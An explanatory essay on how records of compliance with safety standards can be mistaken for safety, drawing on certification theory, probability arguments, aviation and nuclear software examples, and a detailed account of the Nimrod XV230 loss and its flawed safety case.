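# When Compliance with Safety Standards Is Mistaken for Safety

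## What does it mean to mistake compliance for safety?

Organisations that run dangerous systems, such as airlines, chemical plants and nuclear power stations, have to satisfy safety standards. To show that they do, they keep inspection reports, audit findings, certificates and documents arguing that the system is safe. Mistaking compliance for safety means treating those records as proof that the system is safe. This is an old problem in engineering, and it now concerns artificial intelligence too, since AI developers publish safety policies and governments write codes and laws about them.

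Suppose an office building has a fire door on every landing of its only staircase, to keep smoke out while people walk down. Once a year an inspector measures the gaps around each door, checks the hinges and seals, checks that the door swings shut by itself, and writes "pass". These records are accurate, but the third-floor staff wedge their door open every morning because they carry boxes through it all day. If a fire starts on that floor, smoke will fill the stairs even though the door has passed every inspection.

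The inspector told the truth and did the job properly. The owner or a tenant makes the error by taking "the door passed" to mean "the stairs will stay clear of smoke". In some industries, that inference was more or less official doctrine. *The role of certification in the safety demonstration of COTS EDDs*, a paper about off-the-shelf digital devices in nuclear power plants, describes a traditional approach under which "compliance to accepted practice was deemed to imply adequate safety". The inference sometimes holds, but it needs five further premises, the first being that the rules cover the hazard at all.

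### Hazards and the work of finding them

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, such as fuel near a hot pipe, or an open door between a fire and the only way out. *System Safety* (2012), the US Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, has nearly the same definition. It distinguishes a hazard from a mishap, which is an unplanned event that hurts someone or breaks something, and from risk, which combines the mishap's severity and probability. A hazard can therefore exist in a system for years without hurting anyone, just as the wedge on the third floor does no harm until there is a fire.

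Hazard analysis identifies a system's hazards, their causes and ways to control them. The military standard requires analysts to consider the hardware, the software, the points where people and machines interact, the intended use and the surroundings, over the whole life of the system. They also draw on accident data and lessons from similar older systems. In the office building, an analyst working this way would ask who uses the stairs and what they carry, and would probably soon learn about the boxes. The inspector's form covers gaps, hinges and seals, but not boxes.

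The Department of Defense standard also ranks the remedies. A design that removes the hazard comes first, followed by design changes that make the mishap less likely or less severe, then engineered devices, then warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone where a mishap could kill. A "keep shut" notice on the third-floor door is in that last group. A magnet that holds the door open and releases it when the alarm sounds is an engineered device, two ranks higher, and it would also let the staff keep moving boxes. The standard does not allow anyone to record a hazard as eliminated because of training or warnings, however good they are.

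### Standards, and the people who check against them

A standard is a document that sets requirements for a product, process or organisation. Compliance can mean either doing what a rule or standard prescribes or having a record of having done it, and this ambiguity causes a good deal of trouble.

Standards record lessons from past accidents so that new designers don't have to relearn them. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in Vertical magazine, quotes an early airworthiness code that required designers to guard chain sprockets so that the chain could not jam, presumably because chains had jammed. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, criticises engineers who believe that compliance is sufficient, but also those who build their own safety arguments from scratch and ignore the experience that the standards contain. In Kelly's view, sensible engineers use the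 standards and also make their own safety arguments.

Standards also let outsiders check work that they could not redo. A passenger cannot repeat the stress calculations for a wing, and most regulators could not do so for every aircraft. Outsiders also cannot rely on accident figures, because catastrophes are too rare. The US National Academy of Sciences' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* warns that a long stretch without a major accident can persuade a regulator that its rules are working when they may not be. The record of compliance is therefore often all an outsider can examine.

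An audit is a check of an organisation's records and practices against stated criteria. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards, but separate certification bodies issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies check that the certification bodies work to international standards. Someone who relies on a certificate may therefore be relying on a company's records, an auditor's reading of them and an accreditor's opinion of the certification body.

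The key words in ISO's definition are "specific requirements". ISO 22000, for instance, is a standard for managing food safety. *Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000*, a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum, explains that the certificate covers the management system, not the food. A certified company may still have to recall its products. The two bodies do expect good management to be reflected in the products, however. Their *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, on the general quality-management standard, describes a certified organisation as one that consistently provides products meeting customer and legal requirements. That expectation is reasonable, but it is an inference from how a company is run to what its products are like, and it can be wrong.

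A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Unlike a certificate, it is supposed to give the reasoning behind the verdict, so that a critic can find any weak steps.

### Evidence about the work and evidence about the system

Process evidence, such as reviews held and procedures followed, is about how people built or managed a system. Product evidence, such as test results, analyses and failure records, is about the system itself.

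For the screen on which an air traffic controller watches aircraft, a file showing that the developers followed IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, is process evidence. Measurements showing that the screen refreshes within the required number of seconds are product evidence. A developer could have a flawless file and still produce a screen that refreshes too slowly. Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), two of them at the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, wrote about this kind of software in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*. They count compliance with a standard as useful evidence because it can help to show, for example, that developers can trace each safety requirement into the finished design. But they expect it to need supplementing with tests, analysis or experience in the field, and they want contractors to give evidence of how the system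 behaves instead of documenting "how hard people have tried".

Other engineers make a similar distinction. *DesCert* (2022), which describes a project to automate evidence gathering for software certification, observes that the activities that many safety standards prescribe affect the safety of the system only indirectly. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes a safety argument for automated vehicles with separate process and product branches. The process branch addresses whether the organisation is capable, and the product branch addresses whether the vehicle can operate in its intended conditions without unreasonable risk. The paper puts compliance with standards in the process branch and notes that the earlier work it builds on treated compliance separately.

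The amount of each kind that people ask for varies a lot by industry. *On Software Certification*, by Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, compares software with a baby walker. Certifying a baby walker requires performing precisely defined tests on it and measuring the outcome, whereas software certification looks mainly at the development process. The paper argues that software certification should become more like the certification of baby walkers.

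Product evidence has limits. Penny and colleagues put the limit of convincing testing at a mean time between failures of about 100,000 hours, or some eleven years of continuous running. No practical test can show that a function fails much more rarely than that, so for the most demanding cases they expect a second, independent argument from a different source of evidence. Product evidence can also be misread. The fire-door inspector's measurements are good product evidence, but they apply only to the door with the wedge removed.

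### Two ways to write a safety rule

A prescriptive rule specifies which measures to take, while a goal-setting rule specifies the required result and lets the operator choose how to achieve it. Penny and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cliff edge. "You shall install a 1 meter high rail" is prescriptive. A rule that people shall be prevented from falling over sets a goal, which the landowner may meet with a fence, a hedge or a guard.

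Prescriptive rules correspond only loosely to process evidence, and goal-setting rules only loosely to product evidence. Leveson (2014), in *The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, points out that a prescriptive standard can specify either features of the product or steps in its development. The rail is a feature of the product. A popular third sort of rule requires a company to run a safety management system. Such rules are commonly called "performance-based", although they prescribe means. The company must have the system but need not show fewer accidents. Many members of the National Academy of Sciences committee at first assumed that these rules demanded safety outcomes.

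Both kinds of rule produce a document that somebody has to check. For the rail, an inspector measures it and fills in a form. The check is quick and its result is hard to dispute, but a landowner who has put up the rail has done everything the law requires. If a child then climbs over it, Penny and colleagues note, the blame falls on the rule and whoever wrote it. Critics of the US offshore rules made the same complaint after the 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed eleven workers. They said that operators had acquired a "compliance mind-set" and were working through a checklist of narrow actions.

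Under a goal-setting standard, the regulator has to judge whether a particular hedge will stop people falling, which it cannot do with a tape measure. It therefore asks the operator for arguments and evidence, and will not approve even a safe system without them. *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (2014) reports critics' worry that this requires more competence from regulators. A regulator checking a prescriptive standard needs to understand only the methods the standard names, while one checking a goal-setting standard must be able to assess any method an operator might choose, as well as the quality of the argument. Whether regulators do need more competence is an empirical question, and the paper proposes experiments to answer it.

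In practice, regulators often check systems even less directly. When Penny and colleagues wrote, the UK's main air traffic provider approved its own safety cases. The regulator sampled those cases and audited how well the provider followed its approved procedures. Although goal-setting rules required evidence about the system, much of the regulator's checking again focused on process.

### Four situations that look alike afterwards

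After an accident at a site with good paperwork, people tend to say the compliance was "only on paper". The phrase can mean at least four different things, and the fire door example can show how they differ.

| Situation | At the fire door | Would an audit of the records find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rules | The owner removes the self-closing arms and cancels the inspection | Yes: a report is missing |
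| Faking compliance | The inspector signs the form without visiting | Only if the auditor compares the form with the door |
| Complying in form only | The inspection takes place, everyone signs the fire policy, and the wedge goes back that afternoon | No: every entry is true |
| Complying fully with a rule that misses the hazard | The door stays shut all year, but smoke can pass through a cable hole above the ceiling that no rule mentions | No, and neither would a camera on the door |

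Compliance is mistaken for safety mainly when people comply in form only or follow a rule that misses the hazard. These cases are harder to deal with than rule-breaking or fakery because the record is true, yet a conscientious reader can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Rule-breaking and fakery kill people, but what is wrong with them is clear, and more inspections and stiffer penalties are at least the right kind of response.

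*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) uses "policy–practice decoupling" for companies that adopt a formal policy but don't work it into their daily practice, and "means–ends decoupling" for companies that put the policy into practice but still miss its goal. Its example of means–ends decoupling is Nestlé, which made substantive efforts, including local training, to monitor and remedy child labour in its supply chain. Many years later, those efforts had not substantially reduced child labour on cocoa farms.

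The distinction goes back to Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). They argue that closer monitoring can narrow the gap between policy and practice, but that the gap between means and ends is much harder to close. This seems right for the fire door, where a camera would reveal the wedge but the hole above the ceiling would remain. They also argue that the gap between means and ends is more common and more consequential. They base that claim on a review of research about organisations in general, so it doesn't measure how often safety rules miss hazards.

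Direct evidence on that last question is hard to find, partly because it is confidential. *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014) collects troubling examples from assessors who had signed non-disclosure agreements, so it leaves out most of the detail. Only one of the published examples describes a product that was declared conformant and turned out to be unfit for safe use. The others show a risk of that happening. The paper's conclusion is more pessimistic than its examples. It says there is little hope of establishing at delivery whether software is fit for safe use, and that the answer will probably come from an "unplanned experiment", meaning use.

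Compliance in form only is easier to recognise from inside an organisation. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that the system is safe, but little time making it safe. It cites the British Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 as an example.

Real cases rarely fit a single row of the table, and neither does the invented example of the office building. If the fire code requires only a yearly inspection, the owner has complied fully with a rule that doesn't cover the hazard. If the code also requires fire doors to stay shut, wedging one open breaks it, and the signed fire policy in the lobby is compliance in form only. If the caretaker hears that the inspector is coming and hides the wedge for the morning, that is close to faking compliance.

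## When is compliance good evidence of safety?

The owner of the office building went straight from "the door passed" to "the stairs will stay clear of smoke". With the missing steps put back, the argument has five premises:

1. Coverage: the standard covers the hazards that matter.
2. Adequacy: the measures it prescribes control those hazards.
3. Performance: people carried out the measures in substance, and not only in the records.
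4. Applicability: this system, used in this way, falls within the standard's scope.
5. Currency: the standard reflects what engineers know today.

If all five are true, a compliant system is about as safe as the standard's writers intended. A certificate is mainly evidence of performance, because an auditor's job is to find out whether people did what the standard prescribes. Anyone who relies on the certificate is trusting the committee that wrote the standard on coverage, adequacy and currency, and whoever chose the standard for that system on applicability.

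### How each premise can fail alone

Evaluations under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing the security of software products, concentrate on security features such as access controls, but attackers can get in through any component. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council report, compares this to judging a building's security by its door locks. Microsoft's Windows 2000 passed at the highest level that commercial products usually sought, at a cost of many millions of dollars, and still had a large number of vulnerabilities. Windows Server 2003, which had not yet been evaluated, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities. Microsoft attributed the improvement to a lower rate of coding errors, which the evaluation did not examine. Microsoft was comparing two of its own products, so this is limited evidence by itself, but the report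 also found no evidence that evaluated products in general had fewer vulnerabilities.

The example for adequacy is DO-178B, the 1992 standard for aircraft software. It sorts software into five levels by how bad a failure would be, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect), and prescribes more work at the higher levels. Level A differs from Level B mainly in its demanding test coverage, which must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The National Research Council committee cites a study by German and Mooney that found no discernible difference in the defects that remained in software certified at the two levels, and many of those defects were serious. The developers had done the extra work for Level A, but it seems to have had little effect on defects. That doesn't show that the work common to both levels is useless.

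The communications software at the air traffic control centre in Palmdale, California, had a known bug that shut the system off when a timer reached zero. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days until a patch arrived. The order addressed the right hazard with a workable remedy, but staff did not carry it out. On 14 September 2004, controllers lost voice contact with the aircraft they were guiding, and the backup failed within a minute. Aircraft came closer together than the minimum separation distance at least five times.

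The guidance software for the Ariane 4 rocket was dependable. Engineers reused it unchanged on Ariane 5, where a value for horizontal velocity grew too large for the space allotted to it, and the rocket was lost. The software's record on Ariane 4 was not good evidence that it would be safe on Ariane 5.

Currency is easy to confuse with applicability. In 2005, viruses infected the computers of radiotherapy machines after hospitals had connected them to the internet. Applicability failed in that case because the use had changed. Currency fails when the system and its use stay the same but people learn something new. The National Research Council committee points out that if researchers discover a new class of security vulnerability, software that everyone had good reason to think secure may turn out to be insecure.

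### How much a pass should change someone's mind

Usually nobody knows for certain that all five premises hold. A pass then raises the probability of safety, but the increase can be surprisingly small.

In a hypothetical example, developers submit 1,000 systems to a certifier, and 900 of them are safe. The certifier's check passes 98% of the safe systems, or 882. How strongly a pass indicates safety then depends on how many of the 100 unsafe systems also pass.

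| | Lenient check: 80% of unsafe systems pass | Strict check: 20% of unsafe systems pass |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 882 | 882 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 80 | 20 |
| Chance that a system that passed is safe | 882 ÷ 962, about 92% | 882 ÷ 902, about 98% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.98 ÷ 0.80, about 1.2 | 0.98 ÷ 0.20 = 4.9 |

Before the check, each system had a 90% chance of being safe. The lenient check raises that by less than two percentage points.

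The likelihood ratio is the probability that a safe system passes divided by the probability that an unsafe one does. Multiplying the odds before the check by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. Odds of 9 to 1 become about 11 to 1 under the lenient check and 44 to 1 under the strict one. The ratio depends mainly on how often unsafe systems fail, because the probability that a safe system passes is already close to its maximum of 1. If every safe system passed the lenient check, the ratio would rise only from 1.225 to 1.25.

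*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that confidence after seeing the evidence may be high simply because it was high before. Readers can therefore wrongly credit the certificate for a reassuring figure like 92%. To avoid this mistake, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for making safety arguments more rigorous, requires evidence both to support a claim and to discriminate between the claim and its negation.

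Failing the lenient check is much more informative than passing it. Of the 38 systems that fail, 20 are unsafe, so a failure raises the probability that a system is unsafe from 10% to about 53%. Although a pass is weak evidence of safety, the check may well be worth running because it stops 20 unsafe systems.

The ratio depends on the premises. If a standard doesn't mention a hazard, systems with that hazard pass as often as systems without it, so the ratio for that hazard is 1 and a pass is no evidence that the hazard is absent. Repeating the same inspection doesn't help, because unsafe systems that passed once will probably pass again. A different kind of check can help a lot. If the 962 systems that passed the lenient check then went through an independent check as good as the strict one, about 864 safe and 16 unsafe systems would remain, and the chance that a remaining system is safe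 would be back at 98%.

The share of unsafe systems that pass is usually unknown, because measuring it requires finding out by some other means which systems are unsafe. The overall pass rate is no substitute, because it also depends on how many systems are safe. In the example, the lenient check passes about 96% of all systems, but the strict check would also pass about 96% in an industry where nearly 98% of systems were already safe.

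### Airliner software, where standards have done well

The best case for relying on standards comes from passenger aircraft. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) reported that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) said nearly the same of a fleet of more than 22,000 certified jets. Both papers predate the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor and pushed the aircraft's nose down. Even so, the record is remarkable for software written by many companies over several decades.

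Rushby's reasons for it match the five premises fairly well. Investigators study every accident and incident, and what they learn goes into later standards, which helps with coverage and adequacy. Passenger aircraft are fundamentally similar, so a general standard suits nearly all of them. Rushby doubts that one would suit medical devices, which vary much more. Innovations arrive in generations 10 or 20 years apart, which gives a slow, consensus-seeking committee time to keep up. The committee issued the standard in 1982 and revised it in 1985, 1992 and 2012.

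As for performance, few companies build these systems, and most have long experience and are likely to follow the practice behind a rule as well as its wording. The FAA also approves some of the companies' own engineers to oversee compliance throughout development. Rushby admits that this can look like a conflict of interest, but an insider may know the system much better than a visiting reviewer.

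Another advantage of standards is that many people have argued over them. Rushby sees a standard as a general safety argument for a whole class of systems, worked out by a community over years, and suspects that this gives better support than one company's argument for one product. But the committee seldom writes the argument down. If the standard requires too little scrutiny of an unusual feature of a new aircraft, nobody may notice, because the developer only has to produce the evidence that the standard lists.

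It is harder to say what the good record shows about DO-178B itself. The process may catch dangerous software, or careful companies may rarely submit any. The National Research Council committee thought that much of the benefit might come from the safety culture that such strict requirements induce. Pilots have helped too. Daniels mentions a Boeing 777 whose crew disconnected the autopilot after a sensor unit failed and then landed normally. Daniels found no public data on how many defects each level of the standard removes, and proposed an experiment in which teams would take existing open-source software through the levels and count the defects found at each. Companies want to drop requirements to save money, and Daniels worried that without such data they could drop one that matters.

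### The argument for direct evidence

The National Research Council committee accepted that aviation's record was excellent but denied that software's dependability can generally be inferred from the process used to develop it. It treated software as "guilty until proven innocent", with the burden of proof on the developer. In manufacturing, an inspector can use a sample of products to judge the process, and then use the process to judge the products nobody sampled, because the factory makes the same thing repeatedly. Software teams rarely build the same thing twice, and the committee said that even the organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. Some certification schemes imply that following their most demanding process gives confidence in less than one failure per billion hours, but the committee concluded that such claims "have no scientific basis".

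It called instead for explicit claims, evidence and expertise. An explicit claim states which properties the system will have in the real world, to what level, and under what assumptions about its surroundings. The evidence takes much the same form as a safety case and combines tests with analysis. Developers need expertise because they are free to choose their own methods and have to choose well.

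An accident at Warsaw in 1993 illustrates why the claim has to be explicit. An Airbus A320 landed in heavy wind and aquaplaned for nine seconds. Its software allowed reverse thrust only when both main landing gears were under compression, a condition meant to show that the aircraft was on the ground. Reverse thrust came late, and the aircraft overran the runway and hit an embankment. The software had met its specification, but the property that mattered was that reverse thrust should be unavailable only in the air. The committee suggests that if the developers had written that down, someone might have asked whether an aircraft with uncompressed landing gear is always airborne.

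The National Research Council committee wanted developers to keep following a rigorous process because it preserves the chain of evidence. Without disciplined records, for instance, nobody can show that the software on the aircraft is the version the engineers tested. But the committee concluded in its report that rigorous process "is not per se evidence of dependability".

### Where testing cannot reach

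The main argument for relying on compliance is that direct evidence falls far short of showing that the most critical systems are as safe as required. US guidance on large aircraft expects no catastrophic failure in the whole life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby converts this into a failure rate. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, then each condition may occur no more than about once in a billion hours.

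Testing for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years, and Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at that level. Service experience is not enough either. When Rushby prepared his lecture slides, *Explaining Software Certification*, the Airbus A320 family had flown about 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure. On its own, that record gives only about even odds of another 100 million hours without one. Even the lowest safety level in IEC 61508 requires testing for close to the eleven years that Penny and colleagues set as a limit, and Sandom (2011) notes in *Safety Assurance* that professional judgement has to fill the gap.

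Rushby's slides, which draw on work with Littlewood, Strigini and others at City University in London, explain how following a process could fill it more respectably. Call software perfect if it will never fail critically, however long it runs. Nobody has to believe that a given program is perfect, only to put a probability on it. Let q be the probability that the software is imperfect, and f the chance that imperfect software fails on any one flight. Then:

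chance of no failure in n flights = (1 − q) + q × (1 − f)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as the number of flights grows. If careful development justifies setting q at 1%, the software has at least a 99% chance of running for the whole life of the fleet without a catastrophic failure. On this account, the extra process work at Level A gives better grounds for a small q than the work at Level B does, rather than making the software "more correct".

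The other 1% still matters, since imperfect software might fail often. Rushby argues that a new fleet starts small, with perhaps 10,000 flights in the first six months, and that flight tests showing f to be below one in a thousand would cover that period. But by the formula, imperfect software with a failure rate of one in a thousand would fail about ten times in 10,000 flights. The rate would have to be nearer one in 100,000, and showing that with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 flights without a failure. The safety of the first passengers therefore depends heavily on q.

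The weak point is the value of q, because Rushby calls 1% "not unreasonable" but has no measurement to support it. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposed experiments because the theory still needed validating. The committee's objection applies here too, since it found no established general correlation between process and dependability. The committee recommends more analysis, which can prove that code matches its specification but not that the specification is right. Rushby reports that essentially all flight-software failures came from faulty requirements, as at Warsaw. The committee also relies on experts to check requirements against the world, but its experts judge a written assumption, which a critic can attack.

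Some systems depend less on their development process for evidence of safety. The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had a target of one failure per thousand demands, according to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. Testing can just about show that software meets such a target. Rushby says that nuclear assessors traditionally assume the software is imperfect, don't count its development process as evidence and rely on the tests.

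When testing can't reach the target, the best evidence for a small q is years of service by similar software from similar teams. New technologies lack the record that airliners have, which is one reason Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*, judges that certification by standards works well in stable fields and less well for novel problems. Engineers assessing automated vehicles have begun to build this record in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues that limits early deployment and extends the predictions as safe operation accumulates. In the worst-case analysis of *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), software that has not failed has a guaranteed minimum chance of running indefinitely without failure,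 equal to the lowest probability that it is fault-free. After a failure, that minimum falls to zero.

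## What went wrong with the Nimrod safety case?

A long service record can make people too confident that an aircraft is safe. The Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, had flown with the Royal Air Force for more than thirty years when engineers began writing its safety case in 2001. They finished in 2005, and the next year a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The cause was a hazard that the engineers had listed but never properly assessed.

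The defence secretary appointed a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the accident. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), turned it into a standard warning about paperwork, and the MIT Energy Initiative uses it that way. But the review's evidence shows that the organisations involved did not carry out the proper hazard analysis that the rules required, so the accident is not a clear case of an organisation that met the rules and was unsafe anyway.

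### How fuel reached a hot pipe

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was over Helmand Province and had just refuelled in flight from a tanker. Haddon-Cave (2013) described what followed in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry. Within 90 seconds of the refuelling, the crew had a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from the elevator bay. Soon afterwards a camera operator reported flames behind the right-hand engines. The pilots turned for Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first fire warning a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. The crew could not have put the fire out, because it was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishing system.

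Three design changes had brought fuel and heat together. The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, dates them to about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

In about 1969 the manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted a cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air from one engine to another. JPT's *Risk management*, an article for petroleum engineers, explains that the duct let the crew shut engines down in flight and restart them. It ran close to fuel pipes, whose many couplings could leak, and through the bottom of the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment where fuel could pool.

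In about 1979 British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit that took its hot air from the duct. From then on the duct was hot throughout the flight, not only while engines were starting. In about 1989 the company fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment. Fuel could now overflow through a relief valve just forward of the bay, run back along the outside of the fuselage and get back in through joints and seals.

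Haddon-Cave concluded that an overflow of this kind was the most likely source of the fuel, with a leaking coupling second. The RAF's Board of Inquiry had rated the two as equally likely. No one can determine the source from the wreckage, because most of it disappeared before anyone could study it.

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, written by the regulator that the government set up after the accident, concludes from the review that it is "at least as likely as not" that nothing on the aircraft failed. The crew and mechanics had done their jobs correctly. If nothing failed, the valve and the duct also worked as designed, and an inspector could have tested every part of XV230 that morning and passed it, because the hazard lay in how the parts were arranged.

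The RAF had warnings. FlightGlobal reported that flight tests of another version of the Nimrod in the mid-1980s had identified the same risk of fuel venting from a tank onto the hot pipe. The RAF took no corrective action on the MR2 fleet, to which XV230 belonged. In November 2004 the air-conditioning branch of the duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which the review calls a missed "wake up call".

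### Three organisations and one document

Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft, so that potentially catastrophic hazards would be identified, assessed and mitigated before they caused an accident. Work on the Nimrod's safety case was already under way. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built and modified the aircraft, carried out the first two phases. Its customer, the Nimrod Integrated Project Team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD), carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The safety case cost £400,000, according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance.

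BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". An open hazard still needs work before anyone can say it is under control, and many of these carried only a vague recommendation that "further work" was required. An unclassified hazard has no risk rating, so a reader cannot tell whether it is trivial or deadly. Some hazards were both, so the unfinished share was at least 40% but less than 70%.

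The safety case went wrong when all three organisations treated its hazard list as finished even though some hazards were still open. Open hazards are acceptable in a working document, and engineers who keep an honest list will nearly always have some.

They did so at handover meetings in 2004. According to the executive summary, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. Both could have found out by reading the reports. But the project team had delegated the job to a relatively junior person without enough supervision, and it did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod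 World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

Dividing the work on the safety case gave each organisation a reason to assume that another had done the checking. The ministry relied on the aircraft's manufacturer to write the document and an independent adviser to review it, which on an organisation chart looks like more scrutiny than most safety documents receive.

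### How the fatal hazard became "Tolerable"

The risk of a fire from the duct was on the list as Hazard H73. BAE Systems had left it open and unclassified. The project team then had to rate H73 along with the other outstanding hazards, and rated it "Tolerable".

George Baber, the RAF officer who led the project team, told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action, according to Army Technology. The hazards were graded at a meeting in August 2004, according to a BBC report of the inquest that a user reposted in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.

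In a risk rating, a low enough probability can make even the loss of an aircraft look acceptable. The safety case therefore depended on the word "improbable", which had a poor basis. It estimated that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. The Military Aviation Authority cites the review's figures of 30 actual coupling leaks a year in 1988 and about one a fortnight by 2006. If the safety case's estimate applied to a whole aircraft, the RAF would have needed about 3,000 Nimrods flying continuously to produce a leak every fortnight.

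Other entries that bore on the fire risk were also wrong, as the authority's manual sets out.

| Entry in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A detection and suppression system reduces the danger of fire in the bay | The bay had neither detection nor suppression |
| The cross-feed duct is in use only while engines start | The duct was in use throughout the flight, to supply air conditioning |
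| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some ducting had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| None for fuel from the relief valve reaching the bay | Earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape there during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back |

Anyone who flew Nimrods could have corrected the entry about the duct, and the mechanics knew about the leaks. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, helped draw up the safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that very few people there knew it existed. The entry about fire protection may have done particular harm. According to the manual, a reader who believes that a compartment has an extinguisher has less reason to think hard about a fire there. In that respect, XV230's crew might have been safer with no entry at all, since it could not have reassured anyone.

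### "Safe anyway"

According to the review, so many qualified people accepted this mainly because they thought they already knew the conclusion. The Nimrod had flown successfully for 30 years, so they assumed it was "safe anyway", and writing the safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise".

Thirty years of flying was evidence of safety, but it was weaker than it seemed. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, so the first twenty years of service showed very little about what happened when fuel overflowed during refuelling. The RAF was also using the aircraft harder than before, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The Military Aviation Authority lists three earlier losses, one after multiple bird strikes, one after a stall at low height, and one after electrical and mechanical failures that punctured a fuel tank and started a fire that could not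 be put out. None involved the cross-feed duct, but the last might have made people more wary of fuel and fire.

Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* is by a specialist who discussed the accident with Haddon-Cave during the review. It highlights a remark on why past success doesn't prove safety: an analysis of past incidents alone could have shown that the Challenger space shuttle was safe the day before it broke up, or that the Piper Alpha oil platform was safe the day before it exploded.

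The assumption also weakened the safety case as evidence. Writers who set out to show that an aircraft is safe will tend to reach that conclusion whether it is safe or not. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the finished document is hardly evidence at all. Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety", meaning safety documents that confirm an assumed conclusion and change nothing in the system.

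Haddon-Cave thought the problem went well beyond the Nimrod, and his review lists twelve faults common to military safety cases. The documents were too long, partly to justify the consultants' invoices and partly for what he calls the "thud factor". They used obscure language and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The ministry routinely paid outside consultants to write them, at a cost out of proportion to the risks, and some of those consultants may never have seen the type of aircraft they were writing about. Instead of examining an old aircraft, they collected design and compliance documents from decades earlier, which he calls archaeology. This left out wear and age, and the knowledge of the people who flew and repaired the aircraft.

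Many safety cases were produced only for compliance, in a format so mechanical that secretaries at consulting firms prepared some of them. They were written to show that the aircraft was safe, as the customer wanted, without considering what might make it unsafe. Auditors checked how the documents had been produced, not whether they were correct. The finished documents then went unused. The full Nimrod safety case could be accessed from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

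Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases several years earlier. One witness, a former railway inspector, said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

The list is an investigator's judgement about "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases, as Aerossurance quotes it, and it doesn't measure how common each fault was. The twelve faults also didn't matter equally to XV230. Length and obscure language explain little of what went wrong, since QinetiQ signed off reports that it had not opened. Archaeology and the absence of crews and mechanics account for most of the wrong entries in the table.

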